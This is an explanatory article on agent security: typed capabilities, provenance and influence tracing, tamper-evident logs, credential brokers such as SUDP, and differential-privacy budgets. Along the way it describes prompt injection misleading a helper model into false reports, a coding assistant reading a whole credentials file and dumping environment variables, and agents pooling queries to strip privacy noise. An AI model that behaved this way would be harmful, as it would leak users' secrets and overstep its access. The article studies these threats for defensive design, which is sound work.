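**The compiler.** Scala's documentation describes capture checking as "highly experimental and unstable". *What's in the Box* (Xu, Bračevac and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in an earlier version that let a program make a capability for a file look pure. The paper presents a new mathematical model of capture checking and a proof, checked with the proof checker Lean, that capabilities can't escape their scope in that model. The proof doesn't cover the compiler's code, which could still contain mistakes.

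Scala's safe mode forbids features that could make the compiler lose track of a capability, such as unchecked conversions from one type to another. Library code sometimes needs these features, so a programmer can mark a part of the library as "assumed safe". The compiler does not verify this, so one wrong mark could give every agent a way around the checks.

The runtime must keep a running program within the folder it requested and hide errors that could reveal classified text. Types also can't control outside programs that the agent starts, so the company must choose carefully which commands to permit. lampepfl's GitHub page *TACIT* advises users to turn off the agent's built-in file, shell and network tools. An agent that kept those tools could read the contracts without submitting any Scala code.

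The helper model reads the contracts in full, so the company should run it on its own computers or trust whoever does. TACIT's types treat the helper as pure, but they can't check whether it retains what it reads. The agent can also ask the helper ordinary questions and read the answers, which could reveal the contracts if the helper has retained them. The company therefore has to ensure that each request starts afresh, or confine the helper with special hardware.

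A contract can also mislead the helper, just as a web page can mislead CaMeL's quarantined model. If a hidden instruction made the helper falsely report that nothing had changed, type checking would not catch it, because every type would still be correct.

The wrapper doesn't protect files from damage either. Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of the project's newer documentation, warns that an agent can wrap any text and write it over a classified file, including the file that controls who may log in to a computer. A setting makes classified files read-only, but it is off by default.

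### Writing a typed interface for every tool

Before an agent can use a tool through TACIT, someone has to describe the tool in Scala. The description lists the tool's inputs and outputs, the capabilities it requires, and the results that should arrive in a wrapper. A company with hundreds of tools might find this too much work, especially if few of its programmers know Scala.

Odersky and colleagues reply that most of the difficult code has to be written only once. The shared part, which includes the wrapper and the connection to the helper model, is about 1,000 lines. The airline and retail interfaces took a few hundred lines each, roughly as much as the ordinary tool descriptions they replaced. Agents can draft new interfaces from existing descriptions, and people can review them before any agent starts work.

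This reply addresses the work of writing interfaces better than the work of reviewing them. An ordinary tool description mainly tells the model how to use the tool, and a mistake usually makes a call fail. A TACIT interface is also a security policy, so a mistake can go unnoticed while everything appears to work. If a programmer described a translation tool as pure although it sent text to an outside website, the compiler would let the agent use it on the contracts.

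## Finding out which sources shaped an agent's action

Labels and type checks are meant to stop a mistake before it happens. When one gets through, the company has to work out where it came from. Suppose an agent compares two packaging suppliers, Northline and Harbor, and writes a report recommending Northline. The recommendation is wrong, because Northline costs more and delivers late a third of the time. Before writing the report, the agent read five tool outputs:

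1. the suppliers' price lists
2. the company's delivery records
3. customer reviews from a website
4. an article from a trade magazine
5. a note in its memory about last year's contract

The operator wants to know which of the five caused the recommendation.

### A graph of the report

The operator can start from a provenance graph, which links each piece of data to the steps that used or produced it. The W3C web standard *PROV-DM* (2013) provides a general vocabulary for such graphs. An entity is a thing, such as the article or the finished report. An activity, such as a web search, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility, so in PROV the word covers people and companies as well as software.

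Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extended this vocabulary to AI agents. They added types for the AI agent itself, its tool runs, its calls to a model, and the prompt and response of each call. In simplified form, part of the graph for the supplier report looks like this:

```
article text     wasGeneratedBy    web search
prompt 6         wasDerivedFrom    prices, deliveries, reviews, article text, note
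model call 6     used              prompt 6
response 6       wasGeneratedBy    model call 6
response 6       wasAttributedTo   purchasing agent
recommendation   wasDerivedFrom    response 6
```

The operator can trace these links back from the recommendation to the five tool outputs, or forward from a source. If the article turns out to be at fault, a forward search will list every other report whose prompt included it.

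Souza and colleagues illustrate PROV-AGENT with a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of a part, a simulation scores several possible settings and GPT-4o chooses one, taking its earlier choices into account, so one bad choice can affect every later layer. With the graph, a researcher can start from a surprising choice at layer 2, look up the prompt and response behind it, and find the later layers that depended on it. The paper demonstrates these searches on a workflow that imitates the printer's, but doesn't measure how often they lead to the right cause.

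The graph should also include tool calls that the runtime refused, because an agent can learn from a refusal. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) explains that a refusal can reveal, for example, that a protected file exists.

### Available, copied or influential

All five outputs were in the prompt, so the graph links the action to all of them and doesn't show which caused it. W3C's standard illustrates the problem with a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced a painting, but the painting doesn't derive from that paint.

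Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of research on agent provenance, separate several claims that are easy to confuse. Three of them matter most here:

| Claim | How to check it | In the supplier report |
|---|---|---|
| The source was available to the model | Read the log | True of all five outputs |
| The report copies or rewords the source | Compare the two texts | True of the price lists |
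| The source influenced the decision | Change or remove it and run the step again | True of the article |

In this example, the article advises buyers to rule out any supplier without a warehouse in their region. Harbor has none, so the agent dropped it early, and the report never mentions warehouses. The report quotes several prices, but the agent would have recommended Northline without them. An operator who searched for wording shared between the report and its sources would find the price lists and miss the article.

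A complete log shows which sources were available to the agent, because the runtime assembled the prompt and can record exactly what it put there. It is harder to establish which sources influenced an action, because that depends on what the agent would have done if a source had been different, and the log contains only what the agent did. The log does record the cause when the runtime itself starts a step in response to an event, such as a retry after an error. In other cases, more detailed logging doesn't help. Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step instead of every text token, and using the rest of the budget for ways to replay steps.

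The operator could ask the agent for its reasons, but the same model would generate the answer. That answer might cite a source that didn't affect the action or leave out one that did.

To replay the decision, the operator takes the saved prompt, replaces the article with neutral text and runs the model again. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so each version needs several runs. Testing the original prompt and five versions that each lack one source takes 60 runs, at ten runs per version.

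Removing one source at a time can still miss the cause. If the memory note also said to avoid suppliers without a local warehouse, removing either the note or the article would change nothing, because the other would still rule out Harbor. Testing every combination of five sources takes 2⁵ = 32 versions, or 320 runs. With 20 sources there would be more than a million versions.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish influence from support. A source supports a claim if it justifies the claim, which a person can check by reading both. If the agent had misread accurate delivery records as showing that Northline was punctual, the records would have influenced the recommendation without supporting it. The operator would then need to correct the agent's reading of the records, whereas bad advice in the article is a reason to stop using the article.

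### How NeuroTaint looks for influence

NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) presented in April in *Ghost in the Agent*, is an attempt to find influence without replaying the whole task. It examines the log after the agent has finished. The operator lists the tools that may return untrusted text, such as web search, and the tools whose use has consequences, such as sending an email or saving a report. For each consequential action, NeuroTaint collects the earlier outputs that could have reached it and runs up to five tests:

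1. **Marker.** NeuroTaint adds a unique code to a tool output when it arrives. If the code turns up in the action, the agent copied that output.
2. **Shared wording.** It measures how much of the shorter text also appears, in the same order, in the longer one. An overlap of 15% is normally enough.
3. **Similar meaning.** It converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how close they are, which can reveal a paraphrase or translation.
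4. **Similar passages.** It repeats the comparison with sections of a long source, because one relevant paragraph has little effect on the score of a whole web page.
5. **Changed decision.** It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action. If not, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision.

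NeuroTaint follows information through memory by saving a record of the source with each stored note and restoring that record when the agent retrieves the note. In one test, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast and uses it in a report three days later. A tool that monitored only the second session would detect the retrieval of an ordinary note. NeuroTaint can connect the report to the original document, then run the same five tests.

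Only the fifth test would be likely to find the article in the supplier case, but it relies on a model's prediction of what the agent would have done. This takes less computation than running the agent again, but the prediction can be wrong. The fifth test also runs only if the other four find nothing. If the operator had listed the price lists as a source, an earlier test could find the copied prices and end the search before NeuroTaint tested the article.

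#### Misses and false alarms

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, a source reaches or influences a consequential action, and in the other half both occur without that connection. The agents used GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers ran each scenario five times and took the majority result. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, the system that checks labels before each tool call.

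| Type of flow | Cases | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact marker | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Copied wording | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Passage from a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Paraphrase over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influence on a decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Source that was trusted or had no label | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Borderline similarity of meaning | 3 | 2 | 3 |
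| **Total** | **200** | **187** | **108** |

NeuroTaint missed 13 flows and FIDES missed 92. The two systems differed most on flows that crossed sessions and flows that influenced decisions, which leave the least evidence in the action itself. Repeated paraphrasing caused most of NeuroTaint's misses, because each rewording made the text less similar to its source.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers connected FIDES to the frameworks. FIDES flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. It is also designed to block forbidden actions rather than identify what caused past ones. The two systems performed almost equally on two older benchmarks that score whether an agent's action was unsafe.

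The scenarios without a flow produced these false alarms:

| Scenario without a flow | Cases | NeuroTaint false alarms | FIDES false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and action both occur | 180 | 1 | 94 |
| Source and action share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Model already knew the information | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **200** | **16** | **106** |

NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in every case where the source and the action merely shared a topic. In the supplier investigation, all five tool outputs are about the same suppliers or the same trade, so NeuroTaint might flag most of them and leave the operator little better off than with the graph alone.

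The single false alarm in the first row is also less impressive than it looks, because Cai and colleagues required a similarity score of 0.95 in their "safe-control" cases but only 0.60 in ordinary ones. An operator investigating a real mistake wouldn't know in advance which cases were safe, so they couldn't make the same adjustment.

When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents, the share of flows that NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. Some of the missing flows probably never happened, because stronger models more often refused the suspicious action, so the lower figure doesn't show how many real flows NeuroTaint missed. When the same model reviewed the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had flagged in the main test, it dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real flows. However, it judged whether each action was unsafe, and a bad supplier recommendation might not count.

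NeuroTaint added about a quarter of a second per unit of the agent's work, and each query for the fifth test used 457 text tokens on average. That overhead is low enough that a company could use NeuroTaint to decide which sources to replay first.

### A log that reveals later changes

The investigation also depends on whether the log is accurate. If an outside firm runs the purchasing agent, it might prefer the company not to know that its agent relied on a magazine article. A hash chain makes such a log hard to alter unnoticed. Any change to a piece of data almost certainly changes its hash, or fingerprint. In the chain that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry's hash covers its own contents, its number and the hash of the entry before it:

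| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent read the delivery records | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent opened the trade article | 7c1e | 93ab |
| 3 | Agent wrote the recommendation | 93ab | d250 |

The hashes here are shortened. If someone changes entry 2 to "Agent opened the customer reviews", its hash changes to, say, 41f0 and no longer matches the 93ab stored in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because no remaining entry has the hash stored in entry 3.

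Someone who controls the whole log can get around this by changing entry 2 and recalculating every later hash. The new chain would be consistent, but it would no longer end in d250. The company can detect this change, or the removal of entry 3 from the end, if it has kept a copy of d250 where the firm can't alter it.

The system in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) publishes such fingerprints on a public blockchain, so that two companies in a dispute don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust with them. It combines the fingerprints of 100 events into one before publishing it, and publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events costs $2.30. In tests, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different histories to different readers. According to the paper, a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is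 enough for a company that only needs an internal audit.

#### False and missing entries

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, whether or not it was true. If the firm's software had recorded "Agent opened the customer reviews" when the agent opened the article, every hash would still match. If it had never recorded the article, the log would contain only two entries, and the chain would still be valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their system doesn't guarantee a complete log. It also can't guarantee that new entries are true once an attacker controls the computer that writes them.

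*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment that measured this limit. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's runtime kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none, while a separate log kept outside the runtime flagged all 28.

Who keeps the second log also matters. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that when one organization runs both the agent and the log, anyone reading the log still has to trust that organization. In the supplier case, the company could compare the firm's log with its own web gateway records, which would show a request for the article.

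*HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegation. Each recorder numbers its entries, so if the tool-call record jumps from 17 to 19, an investigator knows that entry 18 is missing. This works only for channels that have a recorder, so an agent that reached the article by an unmonitored route would leave no gap.

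### What researchers can measure

The June 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues covers 71 works and lists 25 benchmark entries. Researchers have established ways to measure whether a source supports a claim, whether a citation is accurate, and how often an attack succeeds. They can partly measure whether a log helps someone find the step that failed. None of the benchmarks scores whether a provenance record helps someone repair the damage, for instance by correcting every report that relied on the article.

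Measuring the quality of the provenance record is the least developed area. The survey found no agreed measure of how complete a log is, how many real influences it captures, or whether the links in a graph are correct. Completeness is hard to score because missing events leave no trace in the log, so a researcher would need a test system that recorded everything for comparison. Influences are easier to check because replay can show whether removing a source changes the next step, but every suspected link needs its own replay.

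Correct links are hard even to define. Two careful people could draw different graphs of the supplier report. They might disagree, for example, about whether the customer reviews counted as a cause when the article alone would have been enough. Wang and colleagues suggest accepting any graph that fits the evidence, or scoring each link by how many people included it. They also recommend scoring the links the runtime recorded separately from those somebody inferred, because only the recorded ones can be checked against the log.

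No benchmark in the survey follows the whole path from sources and tool outputs through memory to the final action and any repair. The survey also found no provenance system that was reported to protect its logs against tampering, a problem that *Agent Flight Recorder* began to address in September. No independent second rater checked the survey's selection and ratings, so it may have missed some relevant research.

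### The privacy cost of detailed logs

A log detailed enough to replay a decision contains everything the model read. For the office assistant, that would include the salary file. Even if the company limits who can open that file, a second copy may then be in a log that engineers read every day. Credentials, customer records and old memories can accumulate there in the same way.

Researchers disagree about how much to record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends logging inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning. They argue that it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to record it. Leaving it out probably makes little difference to an investigator trying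 to find out what influenced a decision, since a model's stated reasons don't establish that.

Encryption can reduce the exposure. *Agent Flight Recorder* keeps only fingerprints and basic details, such as the tool's name and the time, in the main log. It stores the full contents separately and encrypts each event with its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three and read only them. But anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, for example through a court order, can read every event in it.

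A fingerprint can also reveal a short, predictable value. If an entry can contain only "approved" or "rejected", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches the fingerprint, unless the software added a secret random value before hashing.

Deleting old contents is safer, and *aiAuthZ* describes a way to do it without breaking the chain. Each entry's hash covers a fingerprint of the contents, so the company can erase the contents after a set period and still verify that the event took place. But once the article's text is erased, the operator can show only that the agent opened it, and can no longer replay the decision with and without it. The company has to choose a retention period that balances the risk of keeping confidential text against the time a mistake may take to surface, which could be many months for a year-long supply contract.

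## Using a password without seeing it

In November 2026, the security company NordLayer reported that a coding assistant had read a whole file of credentials in ten separate sessions, although it needed only one credential. A credential is a password, key or similar string that proves a program may use a service. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, an engineer had asked the assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed it to a configuration file containing an access token for GitLab, a service for storing and reviewing code. The file also held production passwords and credentials for the human resources and business intelligence systems. Each of the ten readings, spread over three weeks, sent the file's contents to an outside AI service.

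At one point the assistant was working in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It instead listed all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs can read), which exposed more passwords. It wrote, "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output," and recommended replacing the exposed passwords.

### Why the company has to replace the password

Once a model has read a credential, deleting the conversation would remove only one copy. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists other places the credential can end up, including logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages.

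Some of these copies are easy to make by accident. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. They found 520 that leaked credentials. Of the flaws caused by carelessness, 73.5% involved code that printed a credential, usually to help the developer find bugs. Agent software adds printed output to the model's context. Developers later removed credentials from 107 code repositories, but the credentials survived in more than 50 copies other people made.

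Claude Code's settings file can contain credentials too, because when a user chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves the approval there, including any password in the approved command. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in copies of this file that people had published on GitHub.

The company can't be sure of finding every copy of the access token, but it can make them all useless by creating a new token and having GitLab reject the old one. Engineers call this rotating the credential. The company couldn't do the same with leaked salaries. Rotation doesn't undo anything a thief has already done, and it achieves little if the engineer puts the new token in the same file, where the assistant can read it.

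### Brokers that add the credential later

An assistant has to read salaries to draft a budget from them, but it can use GitLab without reading the access token, because the token only has to reach GitLab with the request. A credential broker is a program outside the agent that holds the credential and adds it to the agent's outgoing requests.

Anthropic's service for running agents includes a broker. *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that the agent's workspace contains only a placeholder for the key, which is what the agent would see if it listed its environment variables. The service replaces the placeholder with the real key at the edge of the network, and only in requests to domains the developer has allowed. If the developer rotates the key, running sessions use the new one from their next call.

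Kenney and colleagues tested a broker that their own company, Corvic AI, sells. Code in the agent's workspace could use a GitHub account, but the researchers found no credential in the workspace's files or environment variables. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained the credential. All 16 security checks passed. A connection to another service failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request.

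A broker can also restrict which requests the agent makes. In Jin, Guo and Cheung's *CapSeal* (2026), the agent receives a capability for a particular kind of request, and the broker checks the address and format before it adds the key. In tests with prompts designed to extract a key for a web service, two comparison systems that gave the agent the key leaked it in every trial, and CapSeal never did. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request. The experiment provides no evidence that CapSeal prevents unauthorized requests, because none of the three systems made any.

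*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a broker for healthcare agents, notes that an attacker who takes over an agent would get access to the broker but not the keys. The attacker could still make any request the broker's rules allow. To limit this, someone has to write narrow rules in advance or approve each operation as it comes up.

### SUDP: approving an exact operation

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, chose to have the user approve operations. Their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, first published in April, involves four parties:

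- **The requester** is the agent, including any tools and memory that the model's output can influence.
- **The authorizer** is the user, who approves operations with a passkey, a login key that stays inside a phone or other secure device.
- **The custodian** is a broker that stores the user's secrets in encrypted form.
- **The environment** is the outside service, such as GitLab.

The custodian can't decrypt the secrets it stores without the user's help. It encrypts them with a key K, then encrypts K with a second key W, which the user's device computes with the passkey. The custodian keeps the encrypted copy of K and erases W.

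Suppose the coding assistant wants to post a comment on a proposed change:

1. **Proposal.** The agent asks the custodian to post this exact comment on this change, once, within five minutes. The request names the GitLab credential but doesn't contain it.
2. **Request for approval.** The custodian sends the user's device the proposed operation and a random number that it will accept only once.
3. **Grant.** The device displays the operation. If the user approves, the device signs it together with the random number and computes W in the same step. It sends the signed grant and W to the custodian in a message that the agent can't read.
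4. **Use.** The custodian marks the random number as used and checks the signature and expiry time. It then unlocks the secrets and posts the comment with the access token.
5. **Result.** The custodian returns GitLab's answer to the agent, but not the access token.

The device signs a short fingerprint of the approval:

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

The operation is o, the random number is r, and the label is fixed text identifying the signature's purpose. H is a hash function, and ‖ denotes concatenation. If the agent changed one word of the comment after the user approved it, H(o) would change, so the custodian would calculate a different β and reject the signature.

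| Party | What it learns |
|---|---|
| Agent | The operation, the random number and the result |
| User's device | The operation, the random number and W |
| Custodian | The operation, the result, W, K and the stored secrets |
| GitLab | The request and the access token, as in an ordinary call |

### Seven properties and their cost

Yu and colleagues define seven security properties and show that SUDP meets six of them.

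| Property | Does SUDP meet it? |
|---|---|
| Every use has an approval from the user's passkey | Yes |
| The approval covers only the operation the user saw | Yes |
| The custodian respects the expiry time and number of uses | Yes |
| The agent never receives a secret it can reuse | Yes |
| A thief who copies the custodian's storage can't read the secrets | Yes |
| Keys stolen before a rotation don't give access afterwards | Yes, if the outside service also cancels the old credential |
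| Nobody can read the secrets from the custodian's memory while it uses them | No |

The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and on the surrounding software. The proposal must include everything that affects what the agent may do, the user's device must display all of it accurately, and the custodian must carry out exactly the proposed operation. Yu and colleagues leave checking the protocol with automated proof tools to future work.

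SUDP can't protect the custodian's memory because the custodian needs a readable copy of the access token to send it to GitLab. Hostile code running inside the custodian at that moment could copy the token, whatever messages the parties exchanged beforehand. Erasing the secrets quickly gives an attacker less time, but preventing the copying requires a trusted execution environment, which uses hardware to protect the memory.

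In tests, a complete SUDP call took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. The tests ran on one machine and used software in place of a real passkey, so the figures exclude network delays and the time a person needs to approve the request. A user who spent five seconds reading the request would add more than 6,000 times the delay that SUDP adds.

Users can avoid repeated prompts by signing a standing grant, which allows any number of uses until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest this for low-risk tasks such as reading an inbox. But an attacker who controls the agent can then keep using the credential within the approved limits without further approval.

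### What a hidden password doesn't prevent

The result of an approved operation can be sensitive. If the engineer lets the assistant read a project's settings, GitLab's response might include another password. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists one-time passwords in email among the credentials agents encounter, so an agent with read-only access to an inbox could find a code for a different account. SUDP doesn't return the credential it used, but it leaves the user to decide what else the agent may receive. For the GitLab comment, the custodian could return only "comment posted" instead of the full response.

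Keeping many credentials in one place also makes the custodian a target. In June 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorized access to secrets that users had stored with it and advised them to replace their credentials. Kenney and colleagues point out that the disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder took or used every secret.

SUDP's encryption would protect secrets in a stolen copy of the custodian's storage. An attack on the running custodian could still expose all of them, because the custodian decrypts the whole collection to use a single credential. A standing grant increases this risk, since the custodian has to keep W and can open the collection without the user's device until the grant expires.

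SUDP also doesn't stop an agent from proposing the same operation again after a lost reply. Each proposal gets a new random number, so preventing a duplicate comment would take a ledger like CapLease's.

Finally, a broker can't control a credential that the agent can reach some other way. In a second incident that NordLayer reported, an assistant couldn't read a company's internal documentation through the official connection. An employee asked whether a newly created access token would work instead, and it did. So a company that installs a broker also has to remove old credentials from the agent's files and environment variables, and limit who can create new ones.

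### Credentials that expire or work for one sender

A company can also reduce the damage from a stolen credential by making it expire quickly. Ordinary authorization tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who has a copy can use them. A short-lived token stops working after a set time, perhaps an hour. A thief who found one in last week's transcript couldn't use it, but the agent could get a new one whenever it needed access.

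A sender-bound authorization token works only with a particular private key. *RFC 9449* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard method for this, called DPoP. The agent's software signs a proof for each request with its private key, and the service checks that the proof matches the token. WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) says this makes theft of a token "a non-event", but a thief who also has the private key can still use the token. An assistant that reads a whole folder could expose both.

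Neither method prevents misuse by the rightful holder. If a prompt injection causes the coding assistant to delete a project, its software can still present a valid authorization token and sign a valid proof. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes the same point about short-lived certificates, which identify the program making a request but don't guarantee what it will do next.

| Method | Can a thief use a stolen copy elsewhere? | Can a hijacked agent misuse its access? |
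|---|---|---|
| Ordinary password | Yes, until the company replaces it | Yes |
| Short-lived authorization token | Yes, until it expires | Yes |
| Sender-bound authorization token | Only with the private key | Yes |
| Credential broker | The agent has no copy to steal | Yes, within the broker's rules |
| SUDP with single-use grants | The agent has no copy to steal | Only if the user approves the operation |

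These methods work best when each agent has its own credential. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared keys. If one agent leaks a shared key, replacing it interrupts every other agent that uses it.

A credential's permissions matter whichever method a company chooses. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to rate threats before and after adding a broker, on a scale up to 25. The rating for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the rating for excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. If an assistant only reviews proposed code changes, a company could give it an access token that can read code but not alter it. Even a hijacked assistant then couldn't use the token to delete the project.

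## A database with a limited privacy budget

A broker can hide a password from an agent because the agent never has to read it. But an agent studying a company's salaries has to learn something from them, though usually not what any one employee earns. A database service can therefore withhold the records and only answer questions about them. The owner then has to limit how much the answers reveal in total.

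### Two totals and one salary

A limit of 20 queries, like the office assistant's, is a poor way to do this because some queries reveal much more than others. The single query "Show me Ana's record" reveals everything the database holds about Ana.

Banning requests for single records doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the company has 20,000 employees, Ana is number 1234, and the agent asks for two totals:

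| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Total salary of all employees | $1,220,000,000 |
| Total salary of everyone except number 1234 | $1,219,918,000 |

Each total covers thousands of people and looks harmless. Subtracting one from the other gives Ana's salary, $82,000. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with two averages.

The service could try to detect such pairs. In *Query, Don't Train* (2025), an agent could request only averages over two or more patients, and a second language model checked each query against rules, including limits on overlapping queries. But such a checker has to recognise every harmful combination, including those spread over hundreds of queries. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) cites Dinur and Nissim's earlier finding that someone who can ask for unlimited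 counts can reconstruct almost the whole database unless the answers are quite inaccurate.

### Hiding one person in the noise

Dwork and her co-authors proposed adding random noise to each answer and measuring how much the noisy answer can reveal about any one person. Researchers now call this approach differential privacy. Let D and D′ be two versions of a database that differ in one person's record, and let M be the software that answers a question. M satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible answers S,

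Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) limits the privacy loss, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, changing Ana's record can make any answer at most 10.5% more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. Someone who knew every other record and thought Ana was equally likely to earn $82,000 or $120,000 could become at most 52.5% sure of either figure after seeing the answer.

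To choose the amount of noise, the service first works out the question's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's record can change the true answer. For "How many employees earn over $100,000?" the sensitivity is 1. The service then draws noise from a Laplace distribution, in which a noise value y has a probability density proportional to

e^(−ε|y| / sensitivity)

Suppose the true count is 4,000 if Ana earns over $100,000 and 3,999 if she doesn't. To answer 4,010, the service must add noise of 10 in the first case and 11 in the second. With ε at 0.1, noise of 10 is e^0.1 times as likely as noise of 11, which is the largest ratio the definition allows.

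The typical error in this count (its standard deviation) is about 14. That hardly matters for a count of 4,000, but it would make a count within a team of 12 useless.

Totals need more noise because one salary can change them by more. If the service counts any salary above $500,000 as $500,000, the typical error in a total is about $7 million, or 0.6% of the company's payroll. Subtracting the two noisy totals gives Ana's salary of $82,000 plus or minus about $10 million.

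Differential privacy doesn't prevent people from learning general facts that also apply to Ana. Dwork and her co-authors give the example of a database showing that smoking is linked to heart disease. Anyone who knows that someone smokes can then make a better guess about that person's health, even if the person's record isn't in the database.

### Ten answers and then no more

Privacy losses add up. If one answer can change the odds about Ana by a factor of e^0.1, two answers can change them by e^0.1 × e^0.1 = e^0.2. This rule is basic composition:

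total ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

The owner can therefore set a total budget and have software called a privacy accountant subtract the amount each answer uses. If the budget is 1 and each answer uses 0.1, the agent gets ten answers, and the accountant refuses the eleventh question. In the scheme that Dwork and colleagues describe, the server can use the questions alone, not the records, to decide whether to refuse, so a refusal reveals nothing about anyone's salary.

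The accountant has to stop because an agent could otherwise remove the noise by asking the same question repeatedly. Random errors partly cancel when the agent averages them, and the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers:

| Answers averaged | Typical error in the count | Total ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 10 |

Averaging a hundred answers would shrink the noise tenfold, but the accountant stops the agent after ten answers. Repeating a question also uses the budget inefficiently. A single answer that used the whole budget of 1 would have a typical error of 1.4, the same as the average of 100 answers that together use 10.

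Basic composition can overstate the total loss from many small answers. If the owner accepts a one-in-a-million allowance for cases where the limit fails, an advanced formula gives a total of about 6.3 for 100 answers, instead of 10. For ten answers, the same formula gives 1.8, so the simple sum of 1 is the better limit.

The accountant is ordinary software and can have bugs. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) examined several widely used privacy libraries and found a fault in the part of SmartNoise SQL that tracks and enforces the budget. It found none in OpenDP or Google's library.

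### Agents that pool their answers

Suppose the company gives ten agents a budget of 1 each for the same salary database. If the agents stay within their budgets but share their answers, basic composition guarantees only that their combined privacy loss is at most 10. Agents working for one user routinely exchange results, so the owner should give them a single budget. The accountant must also subtract each query's privacy loss from the budget before it releases the answer, for the same reason that sub-agents sharing money must reserve it before they spend it.

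*Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) analyses a service that sets a separate privacy limit for each account. Under its more advanced composition formula, the privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of accounts that pool their answers, so nine such accounts have roughly three times the loss that the provider advertises for one.

The owner can reduce this loss by coordinating the noise. *DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) describes a database whose analysts have different limits. If two analysts use up limits of 0.3 and 0.5, their combined loss is at least 0.5 and could be as high as 0.8. DProvDB keeps it near the lower figure by creating one noisy result for the analyst with the higher limit and adding further noise to that result for the other. Pooling the two results then reveals nothing beyond what the more accurate one reveals. A table records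 the loss for each analyst and each set of results, with limits on every row, every column and the whole table.

A shared budget for one database doesn't cover what agents learn elsewhere. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tested teams in which each agent held different data, and found that individually harmless answers could reveal a private fact when combined.

### Reusing an answer costs nothing

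Once the service has released a noisy count of 4,012, the agent can read it repeatedly, round it, put it in a report or pass it to every other agent. None of this uses more of the budget, because the number contains no more information about Ana than it did when it was released. Researchers call this property post-processing. It holds as long as nobody makes a new calculation from the original records.

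A privacy accountant only has to count new releases of information, however many agents later read them, but the ledger must count every use of a permission. If an agent uses an approval for one $500 payment twice, the caterer receives $1,000.

A privacy service should therefore save its answers. If a reply gets lost and the agent asks again, the service can resend the saved answer without using more of the privacy budget. Running the query again with fresh noise would use another 0.1 and give the agent a second answer to average with the first.

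### A resource that never comes back

Luo and colleagues built PrivateKube, which manages privacy budgets alongside processors and memory. It extends Kubernetes, software that assigns computing jobs to machines. A processor becomes available again when a job finishes, but the privacy budget the job used never does.

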